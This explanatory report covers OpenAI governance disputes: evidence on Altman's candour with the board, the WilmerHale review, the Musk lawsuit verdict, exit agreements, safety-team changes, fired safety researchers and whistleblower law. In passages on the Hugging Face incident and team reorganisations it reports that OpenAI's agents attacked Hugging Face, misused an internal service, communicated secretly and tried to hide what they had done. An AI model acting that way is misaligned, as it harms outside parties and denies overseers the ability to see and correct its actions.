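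Press reports give different lengths for Sutskever's memos to the board. Lawyers established at the deposition that the memo about Altman ran to 52 pages. Sutskever also sent the board a separate memo criticising Brockman. The New Yorker's figure of about 70 pages probably covers both, which would make the Brockman memo about 18 pages long. The figure of more than 200 pages refers to other documents that the magazine's reporters obtained.

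OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, used the deposition to show how little of the memo Sutskever had checked. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo claimed, for example, that Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman once ran, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, publicly denied in 2024 that it had fired Altman and said it had asked him to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI.

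Sutskever had named several people the directors might want to talk to, but he did not know of any director who had talked to them. Asked why he had not approached witnesses himself, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but had not learned any facts that changed his view.

Some of the memo did draw on his own experience. He said Altman had told him and another researcher, Jakub, conflicting things about how the company would be run. That is direct evidence of inconsistency but weaker evidence of lying, since a manager who avoids arguments or keeps changing his mind can leave two people with opposite impressions.

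Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and was waiting until most directors were "not obviously friendly" with Altman. A director who has lost confidence in a chief executive can do little until he has the votes, though critics could see the wait as a plot. The delay gave Sutskever plenty of time to check his evidence. The directors could have spent two more weeks interviewing the people named in the memo. Altman might have found out, but they would have had something to show employees on 17 November.

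### ChatGPT's launch and the startup fund

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In May 2024, Toner said on a podcast that the board had learned of the launch from Twitter. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reported that she repeated this under oath. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time of the launch, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication".

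Taylor and Summers responded for OpenAI in The Economist in May 2024, writing that the company had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. They did not deny that managers had failed to tell the board about the release, so the two sides disagree about whether the directors needed to know.

OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to become famous, and Altman may not have thought the launch important enough to mention to the board. Even if nobody lied, this was a failure of candour, because the directors' job was to oversee how a safety-minded nonprofit released AI to the public, and a short email would have been enough to inform them.

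The second complaint concerned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. OpenAI announced the fund in 2021, but Altman legally owned it. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, though he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. According to the Wall Street Journal, directors began asking questions after one overheard a conversation about the fund at a dinner party in 2023.

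OpenAI said that the arrangement was temporary, that it had been the quickest way to set up the fund, and that Altman had no financial interest in it. He gave up control of the fund in March 2024. Even if OpenAI's account is right, the board could not have judged whether the arrangement was a conflict of interest, because it did not know about it.

Altman also owns stakes in companies that have done deals with OpenAI, such as Helion Energy and the chipmaker Cerebras. Musk's lawyers valued these stakes at more than $1.65 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Owning such stakes is not dishonest if the directors know about them and someone else negotiates the deals.

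### What Altman said about Toner

In October 2023, Toner and colleagues published a research paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Altman wanted her off the board. Sutskever considered the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported asking her to leave.

The complaint is about how Altman tried to remove Toner from the board. The New York Times reported in December 2023 that he had told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner removed, and that McCauley called this "absolutely false". An OpenAI spokeswoman said Altman remembered the conversations very differently. In May 2024, Toner accused him of lying to the other directors to push her out.

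In March 2024, Altman apologised for not handling a disagreement with a former director with "more grace and care", but he did not admit to saying anything false. McCauley knows her own opinion best, but only the directors who spoke to Altman can report what he told them. If both accounts are accurate, the allegation is serious, because a chief executive who misreports one director's views to another can prevent a board from acting together. The alleged attempt failed when the directors compared notes, and it probably helped convince them to act.

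### The deployment safety board

The most important disputes concern the deployment safety board, an internal OpenAI body that reviewed new models before release. It was separate from the board of directors, which relied on managers to tell it whether these reviews had taken place. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had on several occasions given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

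The Wall Street Journal later described two examples. In late 2022, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three new features for GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board had reviewed it. An outside director heard about the test from an employee after a six-hour board meeting in which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it.

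Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, told the jury in 2026 that the Indian release had posed no major risk, CryptoRank reported. She worried about the precedent because she wanted reliable safety processes. Her point is a good one, because managers who skip a review are guessing whether a model is dangerous, even if they guess correctly.

Murati described a third case under oath. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, reported that Altman had wrongly told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, Murati answered "no". Sutskever's deposition indicates that the model was GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced 11 days before it dismissed Altman.

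According to TokenFeed, a minor news site, Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, found that his account differed from Altman's, and made sure the model went through the review anyway. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, however, contended in court that Altman had released the model without a safety review, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Sutskever had listed the episode in his memo under a heading about lying, but he admitted in 2025 that he did not know whether the review had taken place or whether Altman had opposed it.

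If TokenFeed is right, the review worked only because Murati did not take Altman's word. That would make GPT-4 Turbo's release safer than Molo suggested, but it would not show that Altman had been candid. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a board should not tolerate such conduct even if the model proved safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he assumed that Molo's version of the facts was true.

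This is the strongest single piece of evidence against Altman, because Murati took part in the conversation she described. But he might have innocently misunderstood a lawyer's remark. Murati could testify to what he told her and what she believed, but not to what he was thinking. Kwon's evidence would help most, because he knows what advice he gave.

### What the WilmerHale review did and didn't settle

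On 8 December 2023, a committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including Sutskever, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, said it had full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and put Altman back on the board.

WilmerHale found that the directors dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, and that they acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to answer their concerns. It concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

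WilmerHale concluded that OpenAI's board was allowed to dismiss Altman but did not have to, which is not an acquittal. Directors can dismiss a chief executive for much less than lying, so the finding is consistent with Altman having misled them or having done nothing wrong.

The firm also found that the board's announcement of 17 November had accurately stated its reasons, mainly that Altman had not been consistently candid. WilmerHale therefore confirmed that the directors believed this, but OpenAI's summary does not show whether they were right. It contains no finding on the startup fund, the launch of ChatGPT, the calls about Toner or the safety reviews.

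According to the summary, the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". This is compatible with the complaints about the deployment safety board, because the directors could have thought GPT-4 was safe enough and still objected to being told inaccurate things about its reviews. In The Economist, Taylor and Summers cited the finding to reject the idea that safety concerns required replacing Altman. The finding counters the claim that Altman was releasing dangerous models, but it doesn't address whether the directors could rely on what he told them.

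WilmerHale could have addressed the main weakness in Sutskever's memo by questioning Kwon, Lightcap and the others he had not approached. OpenAI has not said whether the firm did so. The New Yorker found in 2026 that the investigation had not produced a written report, according to Tech Brew. Companies sometimes prefer spoken findings because opponents in a lawsuit can demand written ones. But directors who joined after the investigation have no report to read, although evaluating Altman is one of their main duties.

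Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, though he was too far removed to judge the investigation itself. Taylor and Summers had not taken part in the dismissal, which counted in favour of their impartiality. But if they had found that Altman lied, they would have had to either keep him anyway or remove him and risk another revolt, so they had a strong reason to prefer a milder conclusion. Outsiders had little evidence besides the review in 2024, when exit agreements still discouraged former staff from criticising the company.

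### The New Yorker and the witnesses of 2026

In April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Farrow said they had interviewed more than 100 people over a year and a half, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. They had read memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. They described the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

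In Amodei's notes, the complaints go back to 2019. Tech Brew reports that his main safety demand during Microsoft's first investment concerned a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any other developer that came close to building safe artificial general intelligence first. As the deal was closing, Amodei discovered that Microsoft could veto any merger with such a developer.

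Tom's Guide's *‘Almost a sociopathic lack of concern’* noted that the investigation contained no "smoking gun". Many small complaints can add up to a strong case, but only if they come from different people. Sutskever's memo relied on Murati's screenshots, the directors relied on his memo, and the New Yorker relied partly on both, so counting the GPT-4 Turbo story once for each source overstates the evidence. The directors' complaints about ChatGPT, the fund and Toner are more independent, because they concern what the directors themselves were not told or later found out.

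The trial of Musk's lawsuit began in Oakland, California, on 27 April. Toner testified by video that the dismissal had "no one single cause", but resulted from a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley said that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and were hearing that other people were copying his behaviour. Sutskever confirmed what he had written about Altman's lying.

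Murati said Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and Sutskever had described similar behavior. She called this "creating chaos". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* applied the phrase to Musk, probably by mistake, since Musk left OpenAI's board before Murati joined the company.

Murati nevertheless wanted Altman to stay as chief executive. She testified that "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart." She was also exchanging messages with Altman during the crisis, and when he asked whether things were going well or badly, she replied, "Sam this is very bad." Her position can look two-faced, and Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, judged that her evidence mostly confused her own story.

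But someone can think a boss is deceptive and still think that removing him overnight, without explanation, would be worse than keeping him. Murati was interim chief executive when the revolt began, so she could have hoped to keep the job if Altman stayed away. Her support for his return is therefore good evidence that she feared a collapse, but it reveals little about whether she trusted him.

Altman testified on 12 May, and Musk's lawyer began by asking him whether he was completely trustworthy, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Altman denied trying to deceive the board and attributed some of the complaints to misunderstandings. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said.

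A misunderstanding could reasonably explain any one of these episodes, but that explanation becomes less convincing as their number grows. This is particularly so because the people who say Altman misled them include a chief scientist, a technology chief and two directors, who dealt with him in different jobs and for different reasons. However, almost everyone who testified had something to gain or lose.

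| Witness | Interest in the dispute |
|---|---|
| Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley | They lost their board seats when Altman returned, and their reputations depend partly on whether the dismissal was justified |
| Ilya Sutskever | He runs a rival company, but his OpenAI stake was worth about $7 billion and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees |
| Mira Murati | She runs a rival company, and had both supplied evidence against Altman and supported his return |
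| Shivon Zilis | She works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children |
| Sam Altman | Musk was asking the court to remove him from OpenAI's leadership |

This comparison strengthens Sutskever's evidence the most. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported the value of his OpenAI stake, which is much larger than anything he could expect to gain by embarrassing a competitor. He gave testimony that damaged Altman even though it also threatened his own fortune. But his honesty does not make the second-hand parts of the memo accurate.

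Altman was probably not consistently candid with his board. OpenAI has not denied that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from outside the company, or that Altman owned a fund they thought belonged to the company. Deliberate lying is harder to establish. Murati's account of GPT-4 Turbo comes closest to establishing it, and Altman has denied being dishonest.

### What the jury decided about Musk's claims

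Musk had accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves by turning a nonprofit he had helped fund into a business, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. The complaints about candour mattered mainly because Musk's lawyers used them to attack Altman's credibility, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described.

On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had filed in August 2024. The cut-off dates were 5 August 2021 for the first claim, 5 August 2022 for the second and 14 November 2021 for the third, according to The American Bazaar. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

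The jurors answered only the questions about timing, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reported from the verdict form. They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable purpose or whether anyone had unjustly enriched himself. Whether Altman had lied to his directors was not one of the claims, so even a complete victory for Musk would not have settled it. The judge also repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence about AI safety, so the trial was poorly suited to establishing whether OpenAI had followed its own review process.

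Musk dismissed the verdict as a "calendar technicality". He was right that the court had not ruled on the substance, but wrong to add that everyone following the case knew Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. Courts limit the time for suing partly because documents disappear and witnesses forget, and in his deposition Sutskever could no longer remember many things.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested the appeal would be difficult. Appeal judges seldom overturn findings of fact, and the date by which Musk should have known enough to sue is largely a question of fact. No ruling on the appeal was known as of early December 2026. If Musk wins, a second jury could hear the claims about the charity, and Kwon could be asked under oath what he told Altman about GPT-4 Turbo.

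## Can staff who see a problem reach someone who will act?

Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever could take their doubts about Sam Altman straight to OpenAI's directors, because she was a senior executive and he sat on the board. An engineer who thinks a release is dangerous usually has to start with a manager and, if the manager disagrees, decide whether to go further.

| Route | What it can achieve | What can block it |
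|---|---|---|
| A manager | The quickest repair | The manager approved the plan, or has a launch date to meet |
| A safety team | An expert judgement | The team can advise but not stop a release, or the company has broken it up |
| A board committee | A delay or a halt, if the committee has that power | Directors are part-time, and staff fear going over their managers' heads |
| A regulator | An investigation or a fine | The law doesn't cover the danger or the employee |
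| The press | Public pressure | Confidentiality agreements, dismissal or the loss of shares |

OpenAI's staff spoke up before several of its failures. Testers told managers that GPT-4o felt off, and some reviewers wanted to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter to the police, but managers overruled them. Before the Hugging Face breach, staff on call knew that agents were misusing an internal service, but the people who later led the response did not. A hotline to managers would not have helped in the GPT-4o or Tumbler Ridge cases, because the managers already knew. Those employees needed someone above the managers to go to, and some confidence that they would keep their jobs if they did.

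### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), which for some was worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused to sign, although he said the equity made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

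Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Jason Kwon, one of his senior executives, said staff had noticed the problem about a month earlier.

Vox then published company documents that made this harder to believe. In April 2023, Altman had signed papers for the company that held employees' equity, and those papers gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel it. Exit letters signed by another executive contained an explicit threat to do so. Some departing employees had only seven days to decide whether to sign.

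Altman's signature does not prove that he knew about the threat, because chief executives sign long documents without reading every clause. But some managers must have known, because OpenAI repeatedly put the threat in writing to departing staff. The company never carried it out, but that is a weak defence, because people who kept quiet to protect their shares gave it no reason to.

Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the company had made the same promise to them. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, about other OpenAI agreements. According to the Washington Post, they alleged that these agreements required staff to give up any reward for reporting wrongdoing and to get the company's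 consent before disclosing confidential information to the government. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such reports.

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, according to VentureBeat. About half signed anonymously, and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter (Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024)).

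The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report something illegal, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet against any law. They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
2. Staff could report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body.
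3. Current and former staff could discuss risks in public if they protected trade secrets.
4. Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

The last principle, that staff may go public when other routes have failed, is the hardest for a company to accept because the employee decides when that has happened. An impatient employee could publish details of a security flaw before engineers have fixed it. But if staff may never go public, a company can ignore every internal report with few consequences.

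OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who signed, credited the company with changing its exit agreements. Fingaz's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* reported that he added that staff could still fear "being fired and sued for damages".

The letter described risks in general terms and did not accuse any company of a specific dangerous act. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* predicted that sceptics would see it as another warning without compelling evidence. That criticism was fair to the letter as proof of danger, but less fair to the signers, because their contracts stopped them from publishing the kind of evidence they might have offered.

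### The safety teams OpenAI closed or moved

A safety team is often the best place to take a technical concern, because its members can judge whether the concern is sound. OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety teams.

| Date | Team and its job | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment: how to control AI much more capable than people | Its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other research groups |
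| October 2024 | AGI Readiness: how the company and society should prepare for artificial general intelligence | Its leader, Miles Brundage, left and OpenAI broke up the team |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment: keeping AI trustworthy and in line with human values | OpenAI disbanded it, reassigned its members and made its leader "chief futurist" |
| July 2026 | Preparedness: catastrophic risks | Disputed |

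Leike, the harshest critic among the departing leaders, wrote that "safety culture and processes" had given way to "shiny products", and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities (Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). He also said that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised Superalignment a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, spread over four years, but people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never came close to getting that share. OpenAI's own records could confirm or refute this complaint, unlike the one about culture.

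OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee less than ten days after dissolving its Superalignment team. The original members included Altman, so an employee who brought the committee a concern about one of his decisions would have been appealing partly to him. He left the committee that September.

Brundage's reasons for leaving were milder than Leike's. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had increasingly limited what he could publish, and that he expected people to take his warnings more seriously if they came from outside the industry. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence were being "increasingly marginalized". He had left four months earlier, so he had little inside knowledge by then.

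OpenAI confirmed to TechCrunch that it had disbanded its Mission Alignment team (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). In July 2026, the company also merged its safety and research work under one executive while its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, shortly after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A company spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety.

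In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its earlier story and said it understood that the only change was Dylan Scandinaro's departure as head of preparedness. But the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). Both sides agree that senior staff in different groups are responsible for different risks, but they disagree about whether this still amounts to a team, so it would be wrong to list Preparedness as definitely dissolved.

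According to Calcalist, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said that better technology needed "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would integrate research, safety, security and model development more deeply. This argument has some merit, because a separate team may first see a model when it is nearly finished and it is too late for the easiest fixes. A specialist who works with the developers can object while they are still choosing the training data. Engineers may also care less about safety if they think it is another department's job.

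The drawback, as Constantin points out, is that there may now be no single team that sees every part of a problem. OpenAI's agents hacked, communicated secretly and tried to hide what they had done, so a specialist in only one of these might have underestimated the danger. In a product group, a safety specialist's promotion may also depend on a manager who wants to launch the product.

Outsiders need more than an organisation chart to judge whether OpenAI has weakened its safety work. The company could publish how many people and how much computing power it assigned to safety before and after each change. It could also publish how long testers had with each model, how often safety specialists asked for a delay, and how often managers agreed. If those figures held steady or rose, the changes would look like ordinary reorganisation.

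The public evidence is mixed. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, which is possible because software can do much of the work. But the pause in work on Astra in August 2026 suggests people responsible for safety still had influence.

### Three researchers fired in October 2026

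In late September or early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that examined the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and on keeping it possible to monitor what AI models do. Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It has not published the details.

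Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the company to remove it when she no longer needed it, but that IT staff had not completed her request. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

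On 8 October, three safety researchers fired by OpenAI published a four-page letter they had sent to the company's safety oversight groups. They denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to The Information, a technology news site. They also wrote that they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or limit METR's work, and that colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

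Outsiders can't tell who is right. Safety researchers handle some of a company's most sensitive information, so a real breach by one of them is quite plausible. OpenAI may also be saying little to protect the researchers' privacy. But the company could have explained, without discussing anyone's case, which kinds of contact with METR it forbids. Employees who work with outside testers need to know that rule, and a vague accusation gives them reason to share as little as possible.

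OpenAI included METR in its embedded assessments in November, so one of the researchers' fears has not come true so far. It is much harder to measure whether staff have become more cautious, because concerns people keep to themselves leave no record.

OpenAI's earlier dismissal of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024, raised similar questions about going to the board. He was fired officially for leaking information. He said he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He had also sent directors a memo criticising the company's security, and he said OpenAI told him the memo was why it had fired him rather than just warned him. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to the dismissal. Whether or not his account is accurate, colleagues who heard it would probably be more reluctant to write to a director.

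### What the law protects

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents and protects some employees who report dangers. The EU has extended its general whistleblower rules to the AI Act, and Congress has an AI whistleblower bill.

| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | For breaches of the AI Act, since August 2026 | No; introduced in May 2025 |
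| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, among others | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law, a serious danger to the public, or a security weakness that could let someone steal the technology |
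| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem | The company or the authorities; the public in some cases | Superiors, regulators, law enforcement or Congress |

SB 53 forbids large developers to retaliate against these employees or to use contracts that stop them from reporting. Developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company, update them monthly on the company's response, and pass reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

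The quarterly reports to directors may be the most useful part, because concerns can reach the board without an employee writing to it personally. A report accusing an officer or director does not go to that person. But an incident can escalate between quarterly reports. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two weeks after the alert of 27 June.

SB 53 also leaves out many people who might see a problem. It doesn't clearly cover contractors. If a product designer notices that a chatbot is encouraging teenagers to depend on it, the law probably doesn't cover the designer's job, and the danger probably isn't large enough to count as catastrophic. An older California law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal. It might protect the designer, but only if the chatbot's behaviour broke a law.

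SB 53 would probably not protect Korbak for what he told METR, even if that was why OpenAI fired him, because METR is neither a government body nor one of his superiors. If he had raised the same dangers with his managers, he might have a claim based on those reports.

The European rules cover more people and give them more places to report. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days, and respond within three months. The European Commission's AI Office also opened an anonymous online channel in November 2025. A whistleblower can go public if nobody acts on a report in time, or if there is good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger, which is close to what the right-to-warn letter demanded. However, the rules work through the national laws of EU members, so an engineer dismissed by OpenAI in San Francisco may struggle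 to use them.

The federal bill would fill several gaps in California's law. It has supporters in both parties, but nothing suggests that Congress had passed it by early December 2026.

Some people bypass all these channels. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at Anthropic and OpenAI, left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could become too powerful for people to control. His resignation letter got more than 100 million views on X within days, and three senators from opposite ends of the debate then backed the same AI safety bill (The News International, *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress*, 2026). One House Democrat called for Congress to act "with urgency" (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). In October, the speaker of the New York City Council invited Coxon to testify while the council considered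 its own AI bills (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

Going public brought Coxon more attention than a report to a regulator would have. But going public works better for a general warning than for a specific fault, which an employee usually can't describe without revealing confidential information. Coxon had also resigned already, so Anthropic could not fire him.

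### What the companies promise

In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. Employees can go to a manager, legal or personnel staff, or an anonymous hotline, and the company promises not to retaliate. The policy also recognises employees' right to report to the government.

Anthropic's promise of anonymous reporting is narrower, as it covers breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for managing dangerous abilities in its models. But Anthropic made a stronger promise in the 2024 version of that policy, which was not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns publicly. It had its own reason to promise this, because some of its severance agreements had contained such terms. Anthropic admitted this in July 2024 and said that the people who had signed them were free to speak about safety.

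xAI's risk framework from 2025 mentions that employees have whistleblower protections if they tell the government about imminent threats to public safety. That adds little to the law, and it would not have helped someone who disliked Grok's instructions but saw no imminent threat. Google and Meta have general codes of conduct that forbid retaliation and offer confidential ways to report misconduct, but these were not written with AI risks in mind.

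None of these policies gives staff the right to publish confidential information when internal routes fail. They also depend on the company to investigate itself. A yearly count of safety reports, with the number that led to a change, would show more about whether the company acts on them than its promises do. A count of zero, however, could mean either that there were no problems or that employees were afraid to report them.

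### The advisers who opposed adult mode

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI announced a council of eight outside experts to advise it on users' wellbeing. The same day, Altman said ChatGPT would soon allow erotica for adults who had verified their age. OpenAI said from the start that it would remain responsible for its own decisions, so the council could not veto them.

The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that, at a January meeting, the advisers had unanimously objected to OpenAI's planned "adult mode". They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get access. One adviser, thinking of users who had died by suicide after forming close bonds with chatbots, warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach".

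The newspaper also reported that OpenAI's age-prediction software had at one point misclassified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. At that rate, 1.2 million of every 10 million teenagers using ChatGPT would have had access to adult mode unless another check stopped them. This error rate firmly supported the advisers' concern about children. Their concern about dependence was harder to test because there was little long-term research on sexual conversations with chatbots.

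OpenAI kept working on adult mode after the January meeting. In early March it postponed the launch, saying other work was more important. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns. OpenAI said it wanted more research on the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

The advisers got the result they wanted, but it isn't clear how much they contributed to it. OpenAI was also cutting back on what Altman called "side quests" to focus on its main business, and it closed its video app, Sora, around the same time. The company didn't stop in January, which suggests that the advice alone wasn't decisive. Investors' doubts and the publicity over the advisers' objections may have convinced the company that the feature wasn't worth the trouble.

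An advisory council can be useful without a veto. The advisers raised the objections with OpenAI before the launch, so its managers could not have claimed later that nobody had warned them. But OpenAI could have released adult mode the day after the meeting, and the public learned of the warning only because someone told a newspaper. A better arrangement would have required managers to answer the objections in writing and send the objections and answers to the Safety and Security Committee, which could have stopped the launch.
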